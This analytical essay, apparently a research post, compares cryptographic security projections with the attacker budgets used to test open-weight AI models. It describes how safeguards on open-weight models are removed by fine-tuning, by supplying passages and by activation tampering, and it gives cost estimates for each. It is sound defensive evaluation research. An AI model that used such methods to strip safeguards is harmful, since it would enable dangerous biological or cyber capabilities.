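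The same extrapolation suggests that breaking a 1024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years, or some $30 million, if the attacker can handle the much larger system of equations. Weis similarly warned that organisations with large data centres are increasingly able to attack old 1024-bit keys. But Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key, the size in common use, would take about 10 billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260.

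### Broken hash functions

The smooth rates in the projections do not account for a method that suddenly cuts the computation an attack needs by a factor of millions. The best-documented examples are attacks on hash functions. A hash function must make it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint. An attacker who found one could get someone to sign one message and then attach the signature to the other.

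Ronald Rivest proposed the hash function MD5 in 1991. Its fingerprints have 128 bits, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^64 attempts. Smart and Thomé recount that in 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in one of MD5's components, and cryptographers began to advise against using MD5. In 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang announced a collision in the full function. An ordinary computer can now find certain kinds of collision within hours.

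Many people switched to SHA-1, a similar design with 160-bit fingerprints. Lenstra and Verheul treated a good hash function as equivalent to a cipher with a key half as long as the fingerprint, so SHA-1 counted as 80 bits and should have been adequate until 2013. In 2005 Wang's team described an attack that needed fewer than 2^69 steps instead of 2^80. By the same formula, a 69-bit key was adequate only until 1998, seven years before the attack was announced.

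Marc Stevens and colleagues published the first collision for the full, unmodified SHA-1 function in February 2017. Smart and Thomé date the first SHA-1 collision to 2015, at a cost of $2,000, but that was a "freestart" collision, in which the researchers could choose the function's internal starting value. A real attacker can't do that. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two messages begins, for less than $100,000.

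Lenstra and Verheul had assumed that users would abandon a hash function once someone found a faster attack, but users were much slower to abandon MD5, which stayed in wide use after 2004. In 2012, 16 years after Dobbertin's warning, the Flame malware exploited MD5's weaknesses to attack Microsoft's operating systems.

### Discrete logarithms and SIKE

Some public-key systems rely on discrete logarithms instead of factoring. An attacker knows a number g and the result of multiplying g by itself a secret number of times, and must find that secret number. The calculation takes place in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Most designers use fields based on one large prime. Others chose fields of small characteristic, which are built from a small prime such as 2 or 3, partly because they suited certain elliptic-curve systems.

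For decades the best attacks on both types of field improved at a similar pace. In 2013 Antoine Joux published a much faster method for fields of small characteristic, and within months he, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé had a method whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the key length. Researchers had solved a 613-bit case in 2005 and a 9,234-bit case by January 2014.

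In 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel showed that one elliptic-curve system that designers had rated at 128 bits of security had only about 59, and they completely broke another with the same rating. At Lenstra and Verheul's default rates, a cipher would take about 90 years to lose 69 bits.

The attacks did not break fields based on a large prime. The public record for computing discrete logarithms in these fields was 795 bits in 2019, the same size as the factoring record at the time. A user who knew only that discrete logarithms had been hard for decades couldn't have predicted which type of field would soon fail.

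SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant algorithms, failed even faster. NIST chose it for a further round of study in July 2022. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version, designed to be about as strong as AES-128, in about an hour on one processor core. The attack broke the largest version in less than a day, so longer keys would not have made SIKE secure.

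### Breaking RSA without factoring

In the autumn of 2026 a new attack challenged another of Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions, that breaking RSA is equivalent to factoring. They had stated this assumption explicitly, but nobody had proved it. Researchers at UC San Diego and Inria Nancy now describe a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring or finding the private key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the method reduces the work for a 2048-bit key from 2^112 to 2^90 operations. At Lenstra and Verheul's default rates for RSA, attackers would need about 15 years to gain that much.

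The attacker needs access to a service or device that will apply the private key to any number she sends, and she must send it an enormous number of requests. Most RSA signature systems don't offer such access, and they add padding, a fixed structure around the message. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) names Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people prove they have passed a check without revealing who they are, as an exception. An attack on it would require about 2^43 requests, and most operators change their keys regularly.

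Where the conditions held, the researchers successfully carried out the attack against a 1024-bit key in a few months on an academic cluster. It took about 1,380 core-years, whereas factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000. The researchers used neither GPUs nor AI tools, and one of them, Nadia Heninger, thinks these would almost certainly lower the cost. Peer reviewers had not yet confirmed the result when the first reports appeared.

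In late November 2026, rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers. iXBT's *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) traces the best-known version to a blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who later crossed it out and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. Neither company had published such an algorithm by the end of the month, so the rumours don't justify changing an estimate. But they illustrate how much depends on r, since a practical method of that kind would make every RSA length in the formula useless, however carefully a user had chosen the settings.

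### Quantum estimates

Lenstra and Verheul knew that a large quantum computer would break all the public-key systems they covered. They left it out because they thought it unclear whether anyone could build one. Researchers have since estimated how many physical qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer, an attack on 2048-bit RSA would need:

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
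|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | About 100,000 | Not compared here |

Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå made the first estimate, and Gidney, who works at Google, later lowered it. The third comes from *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster and colleagues, 2026), which uses a more compact family of error-correcting codes. The estimates fell 200-fold in less than seven years, halving about every 11 months.

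That rate exaggerates the progress. Between 2019 and 2025 the estimated number of qubits needed fell about 20-fold while the permitted running time rose about 21-fold, so the product of the two hardly changed. The trade still helps an attacker, because running a smaller machine for a week is much easier than building one with 20 million working qubits. The 2026 estimate also assumes a different kind of machine, since codes of this type generally need hard-to-build connections between distant qubits.

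These estimates have no reference point like DES or the 512-bit factorisation. Nobody has run even a small version of the attack that would test them, and Cook describes existing quantum computers as irrelevant to cryptography so far. An attacker's progress depends on the number of qubits required and the number engineers can build, and only the first has a published series that bears directly on RSA. This is one reason the deadlines for post-quantum cryptography are based on policy goals rather than a forecast.

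### What longer keys can cover

Gradual progress turned out to be manageable even though the assumed rate was badly wrong. If factoring methods had improved twice as fast as Lenstra and Verheul assumed, halving the computation needed every nine months, their formula would have given about 2,480 bits for 2020. A user who didn't know which rate was right could have chosen 3,072 bits and been safe even at the faster rate.

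No comparable choice would have protected users of SIKE or of small-characteristic fields. They needed a different algorithm, and so did users of MD5 and SHA-1. Hash function users had a replacement in time because NIST had standardised the stronger SHA-2 family in 2001, before Wang's attacks. NIST then held a competition for a further alternative, SHA-3, and chose the winner in 2012. Users of MD5 were in danger for so long because they didn't switch to an available replacement.

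A company that stops accepting SHA-1 signatures is protected against new forgeries, but switching ciphers doesn't protect encrypted files that a thief has already copied. A developer can't replace published weights either, so a projection for an open-weight model has to treat a sudden advance in elicitation as a separate risk rather than as a faster yearly rate.

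## The attacker budgets used to test open-weight models

A projection for an open-weight model needs a starting figure, just as Lenstra and Verheul's formula needed the cost of breaking DES. The closest equivalent is the budget testers have given their simulated attackers. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Most other figures come from academic studies of safeguards, which simulate attackers with much smaller budgets.

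### OpenAI's seven-figure attacker

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models the company released in August 2025. The simulated attacker understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers) and can collect specialist data. The attacker also has a large computing budget, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours", but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

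"Seven figures" could mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million, and it describes what the attacker could spend, not the itemised cost of the tests. It also leaves out OpenAI's own training software and most effective in-house methods, which its staff used in the tests. These are hard to buy, so an outsider might have to spend much more to match OpenAI's staff.

The testers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusal rates for unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether it would reach the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared the result with o3, a closed model OpenAI had rated below High.

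Fine-tuning raised many of the biology scores, mostly because the model no longer refused and could search the web. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests. It scored one point higher on the fourth, which covers practical knowledge that experts rarely write down. It remained below the expert score of 54% at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

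OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest, usually by a small margin, but it was clearly ahead on a new test based on unpublished protocols. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other three, so the comparison probably overstates how much the release added to what attackers could already do.

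The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and kept a harder, professional set for the final test. The score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, and had little to do with hacking itself. OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

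OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this evidence and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, including that OpenAI state the computing, expertise and data it assumed attackers would have. OpenAI adopted nine of them, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. But OpenAI considered only proposals it could carry out within 14 working days. It also did not publish the criteria for rating a model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see that the model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far it was from the threshold.

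OpenAI reported an unsuccessful attack, so its result doesn't give the price of a successful one, as the 1980 estimate for DES did. Nobody knows what budget would have brought gpt-oss to High, so the security margin is unknown. The attack on the model's refusals did succeed, but removing refusals costs so little that there is no margin to project.

### What 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that developers apply before training. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. An attacker has to teach such a model the missing knowledge, which should be harder than getting a model to reveal what it already knows. The stricter of their two filters discarded about 8% of the documents meant for the main phase of training, with no apparent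 loss of other abilities.

They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They measured the effect with a public test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. O'Brien reports that the filtered models improved but still scored well below a model trained on unfiltered data. By comparison, attackers usually need no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

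Attackers could still get around the filter by supplying a passage that contained the answer, unless the developers had added circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Tampering with the model's internal calculations while it ran also worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions without a list of options.

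The 10,000 steps would cost an attacker about $30. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 1.3×10^19 operations here. A modern GPU that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second would need about nine hours, at $3.50 an hour, roughly the price implied by Lu's factoring of RSA-260. Casper and colleagues likewise write that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

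They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The documents they used came from a project that spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests, and they suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good data. If so, computing would be less than 1% of the attacker's costs. But the data can be copied, so only the first attacker has to pay for it.

The cost of training a replacement model also limits how much protection the filter can give. At the same assumed prices, the computing to train one of these models on 550 billion tokens would cost about $55,000. An attacker with that much money and the necessary skill could train an unfiltered equivalent on ordinary web text. These are small research models, and the limit would be much higher for a leading one.

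The result also doesn't necessarily hold for other filters. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a model trained on the full amount, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how developers do it.

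### When outsiders test a defence

Developers of safeguards tend to report much better results than others can reproduce. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. Papers that propose defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defence in outside tests withstands only several hundred.

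To make results comparable, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against the same nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored the answers' harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model, including five with added defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. One defence, called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

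They also repeated some tests with a weaker attacker, who had at most 64 steps and a dataset in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. A defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 against this attacker, but none of the defences in this comparison brought any model below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. Testing only the weaker attacker could have made Booster look like a near-complete success.

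Zloczower and colleagues instead varied the length of the attack, testing six defences on four models and continuing to train them. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs against defended models, though the defences delayed the attack in most tests. For one model at the fastest training rate, every defended version ended within 0.013 of the undefended one in harmfulness. They recommend always running the same attack on an undefended copy to measure how much work the defence adds for the attacker.

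Newer defences may do better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) prepares a model for long attacks by simulating them during training. It reports attack success rates 53% to 68% lower than with the next-best method, although these results come from the developers' own tests. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a model with a small protected part, which the developer might encrypt. It assumes a low-budget attacker and excludes anyone who bypasses or replaces the protected part, reasoning that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That assumption is legitimate for low-budget attackers, but a better-funded attacker would bypass or replace the protected part.

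### Comparing the budgets

| Test | Budget as reported | Approximate computing cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Seven figures in GPU time, plus in-house software and specialist data | $1 million to $10 million | Refusals almost gone, abilities below o3 on most tests |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | $30 | Knowledge well below that of the unfiltered model |
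| Casper and colleagues, review of outside tests | Several hundred steps | A few dollars | Safeguards undone |
| Hossain and colleagues, full-strength attacks | 40 settings per attack and model | Not estimated | Every model harmful |
| Hossain and colleagues, weakened attack | Up to 64 steps, 2% harmful data | Under $1 per run | Some defences helped |

Only OpenAI stated its budget in dollars. The other costs are rough conversions that cover only computing. The estimates for the shorter attacks assume a model of about seven or eight billion parameters and steps of the same size as in *Deep Ignorance*.

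Steps are a poor unit of budget because each step is one adjustment of the weights, and the amount of text used per step varies. *Deep Ignorance* used about 30,000 tokens per step. Counting tokens accounts for this variation, but each token takes ten times as much computation to process in a model with ten times as many parameters. Budgets in dollars can be compared between models if the tester gives a date and a price for computing.

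A budget stated in any of the three units can leave out the search for a good attack. An attacker who tries 40 settings has to do 40 runs, even if the paper reports only the best one. Once somebody publishes those settings, the next attacker needs only one run.

OpenAI's simulated attacker had at least 33,000 times as much money for computing as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Against a cipher, that ratio would let an attacker break a key 15 bits longer. It does not mean that gpt-oss is 15 bits stronger, because the two attackers targeted different models and had different aims, and the one in *Deep Ignorance* might have achieved much more with a larger budget.

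### Why a budget is not a key length

Searching twice as many of a cipher's keys makes an attacker twice as likely to find the right one, but there is no similar rule for predicting how a model that withstood 10,000 training steps would hold up against 20,000. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects the success of training on it. Cryptographers haven't proved that breaking AES takes 2^128 steps either, but they have spent more than two decades looking for a practical shortcut. Defences for open-weight models have a much shorter record, and outside testers have broken most of the ones they tested.

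An attack on a model also takes several resources that can't always be traded for one another. A novice with $1 million may not be able to hire a team as good as OpenAI's, and a skilled team may lack the right data. Attackers will choose the route that is easiest for them, so a safeguard is only as strong as the easiest way around it. Filtering training data makes it hard to teach a model a subject, but someone who already has the relevant document can paste it into the prompt. NIST rates a combination of algorithms by its weakest member for the same reason.

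An attack's measured success also depends on the test. With the same training, gpt-oss beat the expert score on written questions about biological threats but fell short of it on laboratory protocols. A developer could describe either result as the outcome of a seven-figure attack. Most of OpenAI's biology questions were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Hossain and colleagues found that their harmfulness score correlated only loosely with three alternatives, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71.

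Test scores can overstate danger as well as understate it. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the requirement that the attack preserve general knowledge, one model's score on the general-knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests, but it may have become too incompetent to give useful help.

Finally, defenders can test only the methods they know. OpenAI lists several that it did not fully explore, including larger training sets, more elaborate tools and further training to restore the filtered knowledge. Tse and colleagues add that attackers can alter a model in many ways besides fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model or removing parts of it. A successful test proves that an attack costs no more than the tester spent, but after a failed test, an untried method might still work for that amount or less. Tests of ciphers have the same limitation,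 which is why cryptographers put so much weight on how many people have tried to break a cipher.

### What a measured cost curve can support

Budgets are still useful. A developer can attack a model at several budgets, plot the score against the money spent, and limit its claim to the methods and budget range it tested.

Suppose testers spend $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million on copies of a model, and a score of 60% would indicate real danger. If the results are 30%, 36%, 39% and 40%, the gains are shrinking, and the developer can be somewhat confident that these methods won't reach 60% even at several times $1 million. If the results are 30%, 38%, 46% and 54%, the next tenfold increase in spending would probably take the model past the threshold. The model stays below 60% at $1 million in both cases, but in the second, cheaper computing or better methods could push it past 60% much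 more easily.

OpenAI's study contains two partial curves of this kind. In biology, having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer did not raise the score on the one test OpenAI reported, so spending more on that method would probably be a waste. In cybersecurity, repeated attempts did help. By extending the curve, OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker looking for flaws in open-source code could make that many attempts, because nobody would notice the failures, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably couldn't.

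The number field sieve formula became less reliable the further it was extrapolated, even though it has a theoretical basis. Curves for AI models have no such basis, so extending one by a factor of ten is risky and extending it by a factor of a thousand is guesswork. Independent testers should also draw their own curves, because defences have often done worse when people other than their developers tested them.

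A curve can therefore support the claim that known methods, up to a stated cost, did not make a model dangerous by a stated test. This claim is weaker than a security level, but it is specific enough for others to refute, and it gives a projection a starting number.

### The richest attacker willing to share

Even with a cost curve, evaluators have to decide whose budget to compare it with. A criminal with $10,000 can't pay for $1 million of training, but can download the modified weights for free if someone else pays for the training and publishes them.

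People already share modified models on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that some models trained for malicious tasks are in circulation. Modified image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face remove models that break their rules, but struggle to find them all.

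The person who shares a retrained model need not intend harm. According to OpenAI's study, dangerous abilities could be a by-product of training a model for ordinary science or security work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result for others to build on. METR notes that such a company, which would have more resources than OpenAI's simulated attacker, falls outside the threat model, and that OpenAI did not ask METR to assess this risk.

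Open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification by different groups, each starting from the last group's weights, so the total investment in a modified model can exceed what any single contributor could afford. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the whole range of modified versions that may follow a release.

An intelligence agency that develops a dangerous model has good reasons to keep it secret, so the richest attacker may not be the richest one willing to share. People who download the weights still need a laboratory and the practical skill to work in it, as well as expensive hardware if the model is large. An organisation with enough money to train a comparable model from scratch doesn't need gpt-oss, so whatever it publishes adds little to the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

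Between these limits, some companies may still be willing to spend far more than $10 million improving an existing model and then publish it. A developer who tests only against an attacker with a seven-figure budget assumes that no such company will make the model dangerous.

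## How falling computing costs enlarge the budget

An attacker with $1 million will be able to do more with gpt-oss in 2031 than in 2025, even if nobody invents a better way to fine-tune it, because the money will buy more computing. Lenstra and Verheul modeled this with one parameter, a doubling of computing per dollar every 18 months. AI researchers have published several trends that could replace it, and the fastest are more than 30 times as fast per year as the slowest.

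The computing cost of a fine-tuning run is the number of operations times the price per operation. If the weights, methods and data stay the same, only the price per operation can fall, so the first row of the table matters most to someone modifying a given set of weights.

| Price | Why it falls | Central estimates of the yearly fall | Applies to modifying given weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on AI chips | Better chips | About 1.5-fold | Yes |
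| Running a model of fixed capability | Better chips, leaner models, competition among sellers | 5- to 50-fold | Only in part |
| Training a model of fixed capability from scratch | Better chips, training methods and data | 3- to 60-fold, before counting better chips | No, but it limits what an attacker has to pay |

### Computing per dollar

Epoch AI, whose figures the forum essay on tamper resistance used, measures performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, it grew about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles about every 20 months, and the interval includes Lenstra and Verheul's 18 months. Epoch AI's older *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a slower doubling time of 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning.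 A longer comparison supports the newer figure. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of roughly 49% a year.

At this rate, a fine-tuning run that costs $1 million on release day will cost about $136,000 five years later, or between $79,000 and $215,000 across the confidence interval. For a cipher, the same fall in costs would cancel out just under three bits of key length.

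In the forum essay, a safeguard that costs $700,000 to break today would hold for three years against an attacker with $10,000. That result allowed for savings in training from scratch as well as cheaper chips. With cheaper chips alone, a safeguard that costs $33,000 to break today would hold for just as long. Better fine-tuning methods would raise that figure, but there is no reason to expect them to improve as fast as methods for training from scratch.

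The 49% figure is an average of uneven growth. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer who had measured the trend in mid-2024 would have expected attacks to get about a quarter cheaper in five years. The figures come from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on the software and the task.

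### The shortage of 2026

Epoch's series covers purchase prices and stops in 2025. Many attackers would rent GPUs instead, and rental prices rose steeply in 2026. Two reports based on the same company's data, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), give different figures for the increase between January and October: 143% or 160% for Nvidia's H200, and 35% or 54% for the older H100. The six-year-old A100 also cost more to rent than in January. Rental prices had fallen in the first quarter, by about 23% for the H100, before demand picked up in the spring.

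*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes a 22% rise in H100 rents in one month to a shortage of newer chips, which sent customers back to older ones. Purchase prices also rose. According to *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* (The New Indian Express), a workstation card that cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 now sells for $16,000, partly because memory chips are scarce, and analysts expect them to stay scarce through 2027.

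The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that renting the newer B300 chip cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025 and $7.19 a year later. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore rent it for 37% less time, when the trend of falling costs would have given her 49% more computing. This left her about two years behind that trend, unless she found a better deal on another chip.

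The shortage may already be easing. The B300's rental price peaked at $7.72 in October, then fell after new US export rules left Asian data centres with capacity they could no longer rent to Chinese firms. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus around the same time.

A developer shouldn't count a shortage as protection. An attacker who has saved the weights can wait for prices to fall, and one who already owns suitable chips doesn't need to rent them. Nvidia's V100, which is nearly ten years old, can still run some medium-sized language models. The shortage is a good reason to expect less from attackers in 2026, but not in 2031.

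Prices also vary widely between buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300 chips selling for about $600,000 internationally fetched $2.8 million in China. At Epoch's rate, making up that difference would take almost four years of progress. Export controls can thus delay some attackers, but not those who rent computers in another country under a false name.

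### The price of running a model

The steepest declines are in the price customers pay to use a model through a seller, usually per million tokens. Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching particular scores on six benchmarks had fallen. The median fall was 50-fold a year, and the range was 9-fold to 900-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was unsure they would last.

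Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell only 5- to 10-fold a year. They give three reasons for the lower figure. They priced a complete run of each benchmark instead of a single token, and newer models often produce many more tokens per answer. Their data start in April 2024, after some of the early price cuts, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate still depends heavily on the score. For one set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

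To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose sellers face too much competition to charge much above cost, and then divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the result for the science questions as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, compared with a hardware gain of about 1.3-fold.

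Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that prices fell much more slowly, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with no clear trend for flagship models. These figures understate how fast the price of a fixed capability fell, because they track market tiers, and an economy model of 2026 can do far more than one of 2023.

Most of these savings don't help an attacker who keeps using the same weights. Customers get the same score for less because they switch to a newer model that needs fewer operations, or because sellers cut their margins. The attacker's 2026 model will need the same number of operations per token in 2031, although better software may let chips perform them more efficiently. She can also switch to a newer model, but the gain then comes from the newer release.

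Chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions in 2026. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that, according to Nvidia, token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, while B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch. A developer who used token prices to update an attacker's fine-tuning budget would have concluded that the budget bought about two and a half times as much computing, even though B300s had become more expensive to rent.

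### The cost of training from scratch

Training efficiency measures how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. For language models, the usual figure became a threefold reduction each year.

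Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C. They assumed that within a family of models trained in the same way, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in score from extra computation, and b reflects the quality of the training method and data. When b rises, the same score takes less computation. k was estimated at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computation needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

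The estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. The saving is fourfold with k from the Llama 2 family and 20-fold with k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1- to 50-fold. They get about ninefold when they track the most efficiently trained models instead of the most capable ones.

The highest estimate comes from a technical governance team at MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computation that any model had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. That minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

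These estimates disagree partly because MIRI included distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model, and Ho and colleagues did not. Ho and colleagues left them out because the computation used to train a distilled model doesn't include the computation spent on the stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example of distillation that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. MIRI also starts from the first model to reach each level, and the first model often uses more computation than necessary.

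The data are also thin. MIRI's estimates of yearly savings for single capability levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some are based on only two models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such scattered results show the method is unreliable, and added that developers may have tuned later models to score well on the benchmarks. Yet the same commenter's forecast for one capability level implied a 13-fold saving over the next year.

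Savings may also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in a small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. A rate measured on leading models may therefore be wrong for small ones. After reviewing the evidence, Epoch's author guessed that the savings are tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

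*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. One of them is for the computation needed for training, while Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is for the price of running a model, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

MIRI's question is more relevant to an attacker who wants to catch up with an existing model, because she can distill a published one. However, MIRI's answer is much less certain than the headline suggests.

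### The ceiling on attack costs

Exhaustive search works on every cipher, so breaking a cipher never costs more than searching all its keys. Training from scratch sets a similar limit for AI models. An attacker who can't get a dangerous capability out of published weights can instead train a model that has it. She needs an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data if the developer filtered the training data, or a stronger model if the published one is simply too weak. Even if an inability claim about the published model is correct, the capability costs her no more than training her own model. Epoch makes nearly the same argument, warning that soon after leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will be able to afford to train such models themselves.

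DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8×10^24 operations to train. At the speed and price assumed earlier for fine-tuning, this training would cost about $9 million. The table shows what the same capability would cost after three years if chips improve 1.49-fold a year and training methods improve at various rates.

| Yearly saving from better training | Yearly fall in total cost | Cost after three years |
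|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5-fold | $2.8 million |
| 2-fold, the low end of Epoch's interval | 3-fold | $350,000 |
| 6-fold, Ho and colleagues | 9-fold | $13,000 |
| 10-fold, Epoch's best guess | 15-fold | $2,800 |
| 20-fold, MIRI's expectation | 30-fold | $350 |

The last two rows are hard to believe. They extend rates from a short period of rapid progress, as Lenstra and Verheul did with factoring, and they include only the computing for one successful run. An attacker must also pay for data, skilled staff and failed attempts, and these costs may not fall as fast. She is also limited to the training methods she knows, and companies keep some of theirs secret. The first two rows are more reliable, and even in those the ceiling falls by more than two-thirds in three years.

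A cipher's designer can raise the ceiling by adding bits. After that, the ceiling falls only as computing gets cheaper, by about 0.6 bits a year at Epoch's rate. The double Moore law for RSA implies a fall of 1.3 bits a year. For an AI model, adding a sixfold yearly saving from better training to Epoch's rate brings the fall to 3.2 bits a year. A developer can raise the ceiling only by training a model that costs more to reproduce, and such a model is usually more capable and so more dangerous.

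The ceiling makes no difference when a safeguard is weak, because nobody will spend millions on training a replacement if breaking the safeguard costs $200. But if a safeguard on the $9 million model cost $1 million to break, training a replacement would become cheaper after about 15 months if training costs fell sixfold each year, or after a little over three years if they halved each year. From then on, strengthening the safeguard would gain the developer nothing.

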